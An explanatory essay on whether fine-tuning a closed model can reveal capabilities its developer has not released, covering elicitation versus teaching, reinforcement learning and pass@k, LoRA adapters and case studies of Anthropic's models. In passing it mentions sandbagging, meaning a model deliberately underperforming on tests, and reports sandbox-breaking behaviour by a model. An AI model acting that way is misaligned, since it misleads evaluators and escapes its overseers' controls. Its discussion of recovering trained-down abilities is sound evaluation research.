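# Can fine-tuning a closed AI model reveal capabilities its developer has not released?

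## Fine-tuning a closed model, and what it might show

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller set of data chosen for a particular purpose. A few companies sell it as a service for their closed language models. The customer uploads data, the company runs the training, and the customer can then query the tuned model but can't see its weights, the numbers that make up the model. This is called black-box fine-tuning.

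Suppose a closed model translates 20 out of 100 Breton sentences correctly. A customer fine-tunes it on a few hundred example translations, then tests it on new sentences. If it now gets 70 out of 100 right, either the tuning brought out Breton the model already knew, or the model learned the language from the customer's examples. If it still gets 20, the model may know hardly any Breton, or it may know plenty that the tuning failed to bring out. In both cases, the scores alone don't show which explanation is true. How much can anyone infer from such scores about what the model's weights contain, including abilities the developer has not released?

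### From pretraining to the released model

A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The weights determine those probabilities, and training adjusts the weights.

Developers do this in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large and varied body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, whose numerical parameters are called pretrained weights or base weights. A base model continues the text it is given. If someone types a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions of the same sort, because lists of questions are common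 in its training text.

Post-training is everything the developer does to the model after pretraining: training it to imitate good answers, rewarding answers that people prefer, and rewarding correct solutions to problems in mathematics or programming. It needs less computing than pretraining but much more human labour. The result is the released model, the assistant that customers pay for.

An assistant's ordinary conversation draws on only part of what pretraining covered. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that models acquire many capabilities in pretraining that do not appear when someone asks for them. If the released model displayed everything its weights could support, a customer could find out what it can do by asking, and the question of unreleased capabilities would not arise.

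The term "base model" is ambiguous. Commercial services' documentation uses it to mean whichever model the customer picks for tuning, normally an assistant that has already been through post-training. Researchers use it to mean the model before post-training, which customers usually cannot access. Fine-tuning on a commercial service starts from the released model, and part of the question is how much of the earlier model remains in it.

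### Two ways to fine-tune

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, called demonstrations. Each demonstration pairs a prompt x with the desired answer y. Training lowers a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, which Donoway and colleagues write as

ℓ(θ; x, y) = −log p_θ(y | x)

where θ stands for the weights and p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with those weights gives to the answer y after the prompt x. With logarithms to base 2, the loss comes out in bits. Take a demonstration whose prompt asks for the Breton word for "dog" and whose answer is "ki". If the model gives "ki" a probability of 1/8, the loss is 3 bits. If training raises the probability to 1/2, the loss falls to 1 bit. For a longer answer the token probabilities multiply, so the losses of the separate tokens add up. The training program works out which small change to each adjustable number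 would reduce the loss, makes the changes, and goes on to the next batch of demonstrations.

The formula has no term for the source of an improvement. Loss can fall by exactly the same amount whether a model has just stored the word "ki" for the first time or has begun to use a word from its pretraining data.

Reinforcement fine-tuning requires a way to grade answers but no example answers. For each prompt, the service samples several answers from the model, a grader (a program or another AI model) scores them, and the service updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It repeats this cycle many times. Google offers this method for its Gemini 3.5 Flash model. Google's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* recommends it for uses that include reasoning tasks and other cases where the right answer is hard to write down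 in advance.

Reinforcement fine-tuning can only favour answers that the model produces when sampled. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, states that a model with a 0% success rate at a task cannot improve at it by this method. If every sampled answer gets the lowest mark, there is no better one to make more likely. Even a small success rate may be too small in practice. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, sampled eight times per prompt, will produce a good answer for fewer than one prompt in a hundred, and its answers to the other prompts will give it almost nothing to learn from.

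### One job from start to finish

Google's *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* shows customers how to tune Gemini 3.5 Flash to summarise articles. It uses WikiLingua, a public collection of articles with reference summaries. A short script converts up to 1,000 articles and their summaries into a training file, in which each line holds an article as the prompt and its summary as the answer. The script also makes a separate file for checking progress during training, and uploads both files.

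To set a baseline before any training, the customer has the model summarise 50 test articles. The customer then scores each one with ROUGE, a standard measure of the words and word sequences that a summary shares with the reference.

The customer then chooses the settings. The exercise uses one pass through the data, called an epoch, and an adapter size of four. The adapter is a small set of added numbers that the service trains instead of the original weights, using a method called LoRA. Its size limits how much the run can change the model. Google's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists a third setting, a multiplier on the size of each training step. Google advises customers to leave all three settings at their defaults for a first job and to supply at least 100 to 500 examples.

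The job runs for about 45 minutes. The service then returns an endpoint, an address where the customer can send prompts and get the tuned model's answers. The customer runs the same test script on the new address, and the script prints the baseline score, the tuned score and the difference.

OpenAI's procedure is much the same, though the company has closed its service to new customers and will stop taking new jobs from existing ones on 6 January 2027. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. It tells customers to hold back part of their data for testing, since a model can memorise its training examples without getting better at anything else. If 50 good examples make no difference, it advises customers to rethink the task or the prompt before adding more data, so OpenAI does not treat a lack of improvement as proof that the model can't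 do the task.

A higher score after fine-tuning needs to be interpreted with just as much care. Gemini can summarise an article without any tuning, so a better ROUGE score in Google's exercise could come largely from matching the length and phrasing of the WikiLingua summaries. Yet in its overview of tuning, Google describes supervised fine-tuning as improving a model "by teaching it a new skill". That shorthand is harmless in marketing, but it assumes that tuning adds a skill rather than drawing out one the model already has, which is the point in question.

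### Latent abilities, elicitation and teaching

Researchers have no rigorous definition of a capability, but they do have a workable informal one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task, so one lucky answer does not count. It possesses the capability if it would exhibit it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. In their example, the task is translating single words from French into English, and a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the translations.

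This definition covers only prompting, and Greenblatt and colleagues note that it excludes abilities that a little fine-tuning would bring out. The broader term latent capability covers any ability that the weights support but the model does not show under ordinary prompting. Elicitation is getting a model to show an ability it already has, by prompting, fine-tuning or other means. Teaching is training that adds an ability or knowledge the model did not have.

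The dictionary test also applies to training data. If the customer's examples contain forty Breton words and the tuned model then translates thousands of others, it must have learned those elsewhere, and elicitation is the natural explanation. If the examples amount to a full dictionary and grammar, the model may well have learned its Breton from them. Most real runs fall between these cases, and a single run can do both, for example by drawing out vocabulary the model already had while teaching it a new spelling convention.

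Scores alone do not distinguish eliciting an ability the model already has from teaching it a new one. Donoway and colleagues observe that both can start from the same performance, since an ability a model does not show looks the same as one it lacks. Both can also raise accuracy as the data grow. The difference matters in practice because someone with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a latent ability, while teaching an absent one takes more information, and the amount needed is easier to predict.

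### What a test score bounds

A test measures a model under one procedure, which includes everything that the tester chose: the wording of the prompt, the tools available to the model, the number of attempts, and any fine-tuning with its data and settings. Write P(e) for the model's true success rate on a task under procedure e, and P* for its best possible success rate, the highest value of P(e) over all the procedures that count as elicitation. Then for every procedure that anyone tries,

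P(e) ≤ P*

Observed performance is a lower bound on the best possible performance, P*. Suppose a model solves 12% of a set of problems when asked plainly, 30% when the prompt includes worked examples, and 55% after fine-tuning. Each figure is accurate for one procedure, and together they show that P* is at least 55%. They don't set an upper limit, because a fourth procedure might add nothing or another thirty points.

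The inequality needs two qualifications. First, the set of procedures has to exclude those that supply the ability themselves. Otherwise P* would describe what someone could build from the weights with unlimited training, not what the weights already hold. Nobody has defined exactly which procedures to exclude. Second, testers only estimate P(e). On a test of 50 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a tester who tries many procedures and reports the best result will tend to report a figure that is too high. Test questions that have leaked into the training data raise it further.

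Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that when testers make a claim about a model's capabilities without disclosing how they elicited them, the claim is really about a testing configuration. Such omissions are common. In their audit of published evaluations, only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

### Two inferences

A customer who wants to learn about the weights can argue that an ability was already there if the tuned model can do the task, or that it is absent if the tuned model still cannot.

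Success on a clean test shows that a fine-tuned model has an ability, but the fine-tuning may have taught that ability rather than revealed it. The result may still be enough for someone assessing the risk of misuse. If a few hundred examples and an hour of training produce a dangerous skill, other customers with the same access could produce it too, wherever it came from. The skill's origin matters to someone who wants to know what else the weights might hold, or what the developer could already do with them.

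If fine-tuning fails to bring out a capability, the model may lack it, but there are many more competing explanations. Greenblatt and colleagues note that reinforcement learning may never hit on a good answer to reward, and that supervised fine-tuning may fail to generalise from the demonstrations or may need more of them than the tester has. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds that a model might do a task best by a strategy no human would use, in which case imitating human demonstrations could hold it back. The model may also be sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability on a test.

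Evaluators care most about the argument from failure, because decisions to release a model rest partly on it. To call a model safe to release without extra protection against some misuse, a developer needs grounds for saying that the model cannot help even a determined user with that misuse. Failed tests cover only the procedures that the testers thought of, and such a user might find others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers have recently added safeguards to new models because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

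The ability a model demonstrates in tests is therefore only a minimum for what it can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that security measures must cover at least the capabilities shown in tests, plus an unknown margin. That margin can also grow after release. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, reports that people have brought out latent capabilities in numerous cases, sometimes long after a model's release.

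Fine-tuning is useful in these evaluations because it is a stronger test than prompting. A model that fails a prompted task may have misread the request or answered in the wrong format, and training on the task can remove such obstacles. If the model still fails after training, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability. How much stronger depends on how likely the training run was to succeed if the model had the ability.

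## When a stronger model could be present in the released weights

Whether a released model could be hiding a stronger, unreleased one depends on how the developer made the stronger one. There are four possibilities.

| What separates the stronger model from the released one | Could its extra ability be latent in the released weights? |
|---|---|
| Only the format of the input | Yes, because the same weights produce both results |
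| Post-training, on top of the same pretrained weights | Yes, to the extent that the ability comes from pretraining |
| Training that reduced an ability before release | Yes, if that training hid the ability without erasing it |
| Different or larger pretrained weights | No, fine-tuning could at best train the released model towards it |

An unreleased ability is easiest to confirm when the model's failure is due to the prompt's format, because finding a format in which the model succeeds shows that the ability is in the weights. For example, the way a prompt presents a chess game can change how well a chat model plays.

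If the stronger model is a larger network pretrained from scratch, its weights are new, and nobody can recover them by adjusting the released model's weights. A customer who had many of the stronger model's answers could train the released model to imitate them, a practice known as distillation, but this would teach the released model abilities rather than reveal ones it already had. The released model may have hidden abilities of its own, including some that the stronger model displays openly, but the stronger model's existence is little reason to expect them.

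### Mythos, Opus and Fable

Anthropic's Claude Mythos is a useful example because the answer depends on which released model a customer fine-tunes. In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), they included drafts of a blog post that described Mythos as "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models", which had been the company's most powerful until then. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model and called the documents early drafts.

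In April Anthropic decided not to generally release the model, by then named Claude Mythos Preview, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* partly explains the decision with a test of exploiting flaws in part of the Firefox browser, in which Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded less than 1% of the time and Mythos Preview 72% of the time.

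If the leaked drafts were right about size, Mythos Preview had different pretrained weights from Opus 4.6, so a customer could not have uncovered the model behind its 72% result by fine-tuning Opus. This is likely but not certain, because the published evidence for the size difference is those drafts. Opus 4.6 may still have had some unshown skill of its own at the task.

Then in June Anthropic released two more models, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied them, states that Fable 5 has "the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5". The models differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic explained at the launch that when a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude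 Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Fable and Mythos therefore fit none of the table's four rows. The released model contains the stronger one in full, and the restriction is outside the weights. This can mislead evaluators, because a score on a flagged topic largely measures another model. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 when the classifiers are triggered, so an evaluator who took that score as a measure of Fable's weights would badly underestimate them.

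Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, again describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Part of any difference a customer notices between those versions could therefore come from the filters rather than the model.

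The relationship between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 is less clear. In its launch announcement, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price, but does not say whether the two share pretrained weights. The lower price could reflect either a smaller network or cheaper ways of running the same one.

### Forecasting a stronger model from a weaker one

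Fine-tuning a weak model can provide a forecast of a stronger model's capabilities, even when their weights differ. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied emergence, in which small models do no better than chance on a task but larger ones, past some point, suddenly do. They wanted to predict that point using only models that had not reached it.

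They worked with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights, and used copies saved at many stages of pretraining. They placed each copy on a single scale, its pretraining loss L, which is its average error in predicting text and falls as a model improves. They then described performance on a task as

Perf = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the model starts to beat guessing, and A is how fast it improves after that. A model whose loss is above E scores B. Below E, its score climbs in a straight line.

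When Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the copies on a task, E moved towards weaker models. Copies that had scored at chance when prompted now scored above it, and more fine-tuning data moved the point further. With D for the number of fine-tuning examples, they fitted the curve

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

and followed it back down to the handful of examples that fits in an ordinary prompt. The value of E there is a prediction of when a model will begin to succeed without any fine-tuning.

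The researchers fitted the curve on copies of the 3-billion-weight model and checked it against the larger ones. On all four benchmarks the prediction fell within 0.1 of the true loss. For MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they could make the prediction using models trained with about a quarter of the computing needed for the ability to emerge. For the other two benchmarks, which test common sense and grammar, the models needed about half. The researchers also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 models on APPS, a set of hard programming problems, and predicted that the ability would emerge at around 325 billion weights. They could not check this prediction because the largest Llama 2 has 70 billion.

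This fine-tuning does not recover the stronger model. It improves the small model on one benchmark, while the larger model has different weights and gained its ability from more pretraining. The forecast can be right whether or not the small model had the ability in latent form. Snell and colleagues say they do not know whether fine-tuning brings out existing abilities or speeds up a change already under way. They also attribute some of the gain to trivial learning, such as learning which answers are common. On GSM8K, always giving the most frequent answer in the training set scores 2.6%.

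A customer of a closed service could not easily repeat the exercise, because it requires a series of models with known pretraining losses. The customer normally has access to only a few finished assistants and no loss figures.

### Several models from one pretraining run

A customer's fine-tuning is more likely to reveal unreleased capabilities if the developer built two models on the same pretrained weights and released the weaker one. Developers do have such versions. Anthropic (2026) describes giving outside evaluators different iterations of Fable 5's underlying model, some with harmlessness training and some without. It also tests snapshots, copies saved during training, and bases its risk decisions partly on the trend across them.

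Sometimes the versions differ a good deal in ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists two versions of Mythos Preview in its comparison of cybersecurity skills: an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger one from April. Judging by their names and dates, both may have come from one pretraining run, with post-training making the difference, but Epoch's scores cannot confirm this.

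With Mythos 5.2, the earlier version was stronger, at least in one ability. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes a description of the early version tested by METR, an independent evaluator, as "stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that Anthropic weakened the model on purpose to stay below a threshold in its safety policy, but this is speculation. Post-training for one purpose can unintentionally make a model worse at another, and a developer may prefer a snapshot that is slightly worse at research because it is better behaved. In any of these cases, if the early and final versions share pretrained weights, the released model could still have some of the lost ability.

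An outsider often can't tell which row of the table applies. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic covers three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October. Three runs in about three months might be three rounds of post-training on one set of pretrained weights, or they might include new pretraining. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, but this doesn't show whether the runs included new pretraining, because better data and methods can improve pretraining as well as post-training.

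### A small adapter and a large reasoning gain

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, are the best models for studying what post-training adds. Developers commonly make them by training an existing model further. How much does an unreleased reasoning model differ from a released assistant that shares its pretrained weights?

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, measured how small a change could turn an ordinary assistant into something like a reasoning model. They trained copies of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant from Alibaba, on 1,000 problems with worked answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. In one copy, they adjusted all the weights. In another, they trained only a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest rank possible, on the main weight matrices of every layer. The adapter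 had less than 0.03% as many trainable numbers as the model.

They then computed the share of the full gain that the adapter recovered:

share recovered = (adapter score − starting score) / (full fine-tuning score − starting score)

| Benchmark | Starting model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
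| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME figure is rough because the test has only 30 problems. Full fine-tuning added 11 correct answers and the adapter added 8, so one more or one fewer from the adapter would change its share of the full fine-tuning gain by 9 percentage points. Still, the adapter came close to full fine-tuning on all three tests.

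A thousand worked answers can cover only a little of competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They probably taught Qwen a way of working, such as checking a step or going back on a mistake, that helped it use knowledge it already had. Evidence from inside the adapter fits this explanation. Ward and colleagues looked for the text that most strongly activated each part of it, and among the clearest cases were words such as "Wait", which mark a pause for reconsideration. But when they tried to change the model's behaviour by manipulating those parts directly, the results were inconclusive.

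The experiment resembles a customer's situation in one respect, since it began with an assistant that had already been through post-training. It is a weaker guide to reinforcement learning's effects, because both copies learned by supervised fine-tuning on R1's answers. "90% of the gain" therefore means 90% of what full imitation of 1,000 examples achieved, not 90% of the distance to R1. Ward and colleagues expect that models trained on larger datasets contain mechanisms that theirs lack. Even 0.03% of 32 billion parameters is nearly ten million, far more than a later method called TinyLoRA needs.

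### Does reinforcement learning add new solutions?

The question is clearer for reinforcement learning, because it gives the model no example answers to copy. It either raises the probability of solutions the model could already produce or leads to solutions the model could not have produced before. To tell these apart, researchers sample a model many times and check whether it ever succeeds.

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then for that problem

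pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice researchers draw a larger number of answers, n, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k answers picked from the n include a correct one:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts looks hopeless at pass@1, but its pass@256 on that problem is 92%.

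Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves the first on 30% of attempts and the second on 1%. Reinforcement learning then raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45% because the model solves the first problem much more reliably, but average pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50% because it no longer solves the second.

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, which compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt or a few. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and often overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion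 weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 attempts per problem. The trained models also tended to produce solutions that the base model already gave a fair probability. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning methods mostly make existing solutions more likely, while distillation from a stronger model could add new ones.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia challenged that conclusion in *ProRL*, also from 2025. They argued that earlier training runs had been too short and had used too narrow a range of problems. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed no matter how many times they sampled it. The model improved most where it had started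 out weakest. But on some of the mathematics tests they saw the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues, so the two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

Reinforcement learning needs a good answer to reward, but it can still teach a model to solve tasks it has never solved before if the run includes easier puzzles of the same kind. The model can get its first rewards on those, and the skill can then carry over to harder ones. Zero correct answers in a few hundred samples also doesn't mean the probability of a correct answer is zero. A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, however tiny, so in the strictest sense no solution is ever absent from it.

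When answers are long, it is hard to tell whether training has created a new ability or made an existing one more likely to appear. If a model gives each correct next token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.99, the whole solution has a probability of 0.99^1000, about 1 in 23,000, and 256 attempts will almost certainly miss it. If training raises the probability for each token to 0.999, the model writes the solution about one time in three. An experimenter would record a new ability, although the model already gave each correct token a probability of 0.99 before training.

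Researchers also disagree about what pass@k should count. A base model sampled hundreds of times will reach some correct final numbers through bad reasoning or luck. In 2025 Xumeng Wen and colleagues proposed counting an answer only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by another AI model. A 32-billion-weight model trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model by that measure on recent competition problems, even at large k. Yue and colleagues had checked a sample of hard problems by hand and found that the base model usually produced at least one properly reasoned solution, so lucky guesses explain at most part of their result. Fang Wu and colleagues compared more pairs of models in *The Invisible Leash* and found that the trained models generally lost more rare solutions than they gained.

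*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, published in late 2025 by Charlie Zhang and colleagues, is the most helpful attempt to reconcile these findings. It used small models and synthetic problems to control exactly what data a model was pretrained on. It reports that reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities when the training problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do, but added little when they were already within its reach or far beyond it. This suggests that each side's findings were correct for its own training runs.

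The answer affects how hard it would be to get close to the performance of a closed model's unreleased reasoning version. If that version's post-training mainly made rare solutions reliable, the released model may still produce some of them occasionally, and a customer could look for them by sampling many answers before paying for fine-tuning. If a long training run built new skills step by step, the released model may show no sign of them, and a few hundred demonstrations will not replace that training. These experiments also used models of 32 billion weights or fewer, and much less reinforcement learning than a leading developer can now afford, so the balance between the two effects may differ in frontier models.

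Because of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found, a released reasoning model may fail at problems that its base model would sometimes solve, making the base model stronger on those problems.

### Why results from Qwen may not carry over

Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from Qwen models, which were popular with researchers because they respond well to further training. Some improve even when the rewards used in training are unrelated to correctness. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards, and its score on MATH500 rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

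Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned the extra mathematics from them, which makes this a very clear case of elicitation. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning. Nothing runs the code, but the model's answers are more accurate when they include it. The training algorithm favours what a model already tends to do, and even with random rewards the share of answers containing code rose from about 65% to over 90%.

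The same training did little or nothing for most of the Llama and OLMo models the team tried. Those models lacked a useful behavior for the algorithm to strengthen. Qwen's large gain from light training is therefore weak evidence that similar training would reveal much in a closed model that was pretrained differently.

Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen some of the test questions. Mingqi Wu and colleagues report in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5 models, given the first part of a MATH500 question, could often complete the wording and the answer. The models could not do this with questions published after their release. On newly generated arithmetic problems, training with accurate rewards improved performance, but training with random rewards did not. Memorised answers are also latent in a sense, but recovering them does not show that the model is better at mathematics.

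The rank-1 study by Ward and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5 model on MATH500 and other benchmarks. The GPQA result is somewhat reassuring because recovery was equally high on science questions. But the study covered only one model. It would need to be repeated on models from other families, using test questions written after those models were trained, before anyone applies the 73–90% range to Claude or Gemini.

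### Abilities trained down before release

A developer may also reduce an ability deliberately. The clearest public case is Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, soon after it withheld Mythos Preview. In a statement quoted by ITPro, Anthropic said that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity capabilities, meaning to reduce them more than its other capabilities.

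The outcome is consistent with Anthropic's experiments having had some effect. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, judged the model more capable overall than Opus 4.6 but about the same at cybersecurity. If cybersecurity skills would normally have improved along with the rest, something held them back. But Anthropic wrote only that it experimented, and did not say how much the experiments changed the released model. Skills also improve unevenly between versions even when no one tries to hold any of them back.

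Even if the reduction worked, a customer would need to know how Anthropic did it to judge whether fine-tuning could undo it. A developer can leave material on a subject out of pretraining, so that the model never learns the skill and there is nothing to recover. It can also train a model not to use a skill it has already learned, in which case much of the skill may remain. Anthropic's phrase "during its training" could describe either method. Opus 4.7 would not contain Mythos in either case, and fine-tuning could restore at most what Opus 4.7 itself could do before the reduction.

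Fable 5 briefly had a more explicit limit. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, the first version of the model's system card described making it less effective on some requests about AI development, using methods that included parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. An adapter of that kind leaves the full ability in the underlying model but reduces how much of it users see. Two days after the launch, Anthropic's changelog recorded that a safeguard that passes such requests to an Opus model had replaced this limit.

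These cases have no public before-and-after measurements of the reduced ability, so they are poor tests of whether fine-tuning can restore it. Researchers have built laboratory versions to test this, including password-locked models, whose hidden ability the experimenter knows in advance.

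## How a low-rank adapter works and how much it can hold

A service that fine-tunes a closed model with LoRA trains only a small adapter, often less than 1% of the model's size. Adapters can still store new information, including phone numbers, secret codes and recent news, so a customer can't assume that an ability that appears after tuning came from the original weights. Some experiments, however, fit very well with the idea that LoRA only brings out abilities the model already has.

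### What the adapter adds to a weight matrix

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. Each matrix W takes in a list of numbers x, which represents the text at one position, and turns it into another list, Wx. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of W. LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), leaves W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

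W' is the tuned matrix. If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns, so BA has the same shape as W. Here r is the rank, and the constant α sets how strongly the adapter acts. Training changes only A and B, which together have r(d_in + d_out) entries.

A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models of about 7 billion weights, has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, A and B have 32,768 entries each, so the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, 1/256 as many as W. With α = 32, the scale factor α/r is 4.

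A turns the 4,096 numbers in the list x into eight values, each of which measures how closely x matches one row of A. B has eight columns of 4,096 numbers. The adapter multiplies each column by one of the eight values, adds up the results, scales the sum and adds it to Wx. Everything the adapter adds to Wx passes through those eight values. B starts out as all zeros, so the tuned model is identical to the original before the first training step.

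### Redirecting features and storing new ones

Suppose a model already computes a feature for Breton, meaning a pattern in x that appears when the text is in that language. One row of A can detect the pattern, and one column of B can push the output towards whatever later layers use to write Breton. The adapter needs very few numbers for this because the frozen weights do nearly all the computation. Ten thousand new words are harder to add, because each needs its own response and they all have to share a few channels per matrix. An adapter usually covers many matrices, so its limit is far higher than eight facts, but every new fact uses up some of its trainable numbers.

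Hu and colleagues found signs of redirection in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They compared the rank-4 update that LoRA had produced for one weight matrix, W, with the part of W that lay in the same directions. They measured size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The update's norm was 6.91. The norm of W was 0.32 in the update's directions, 0.02 in random directions and 21.67 in its own four strongest directions. The update therefore amplified directions that were already weakly present in W, by a factor of about 21. At rank 64 the factor was only about 2.

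A very small rank was enough for the tasks Hu and colleagues tried. On WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, a rank-1 adapter scored 74.1% and a rank-64 adapter scored 73.9%, against 73.8% for full fine-tuning. But they did not expect a small rank to be enough for every task. If a task were in a language missing from the pretraining data, they thought retraining the whole model could certainly beat a low-rank adapter. An example would be a task in Breton for a model that saw no Breton in pretraining.

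LoRA also adds new directions to a model's weight matrices, as well as amplifying existing ones. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that some of these new directions are strong, and that full fine-tuning does not produce them. They call them intruder dimensions. When they shrank these directions after training, the model got better at predicting text like its pretraining data and lost very little on the fine-tuning task, so the directions had done more to damage old abilities than to produce the new one.

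### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, is the most useful study for fine-tuning jobs of the size customers run. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models using adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 and compared the results with full fine-tuning. For each setting, it tried a range of learning rates, which control the size of each training step.

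In supervised fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, high-rank adapters followed almost the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters also followed it at first, but they fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. After that, their loss kept falling, but more slowly.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to capacity. LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning as long as the adapter has more trainable numbers than there are bits of information to learn. The lab estimates that supervised data contains at most roughly 1 bit per token. A customer with 500 examples whose answers average 200 tokens has 100,000 tokens, or at most about 100,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-weight model has about 3 million trainable numbers, so most customers' jobs need far less than its full capacity.

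LoRA can still do badly if the learning rate is too low or the adapter is applied to the wrong matrices. Its best learning rate was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps fifteen times in runs of under 100 steps, so a rate copied from full fine-tuning will train the adapter too slowly. Each layer of a language model has attention matrices, which combine information from different positions in the text, and MLP matrices, which process each position separately and hold most of the weights. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, and many later researchers did the same. But on Llama-3.1-8B, an attention-only adapter of rank 256 did worse than an MLP-only adapter of rank 128, although each had about 250 million trainable numbers. Adapting both kinds was no better than adapting the MLP matrices alone.

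For supervised fine-tuning, the lab compared the models' losses, not the quality of their answers. A later experiment on customer-service procedures showed that an adapter can match full fine-tuning on loss and still behave worse.

### One bit per graded answer

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning, this time in the accuracy of the answers. Thinking Machines Lab had expected this because a grade carries so little information. If a model answers correctly with probability p, a right-or-wrong grade carries on average

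H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

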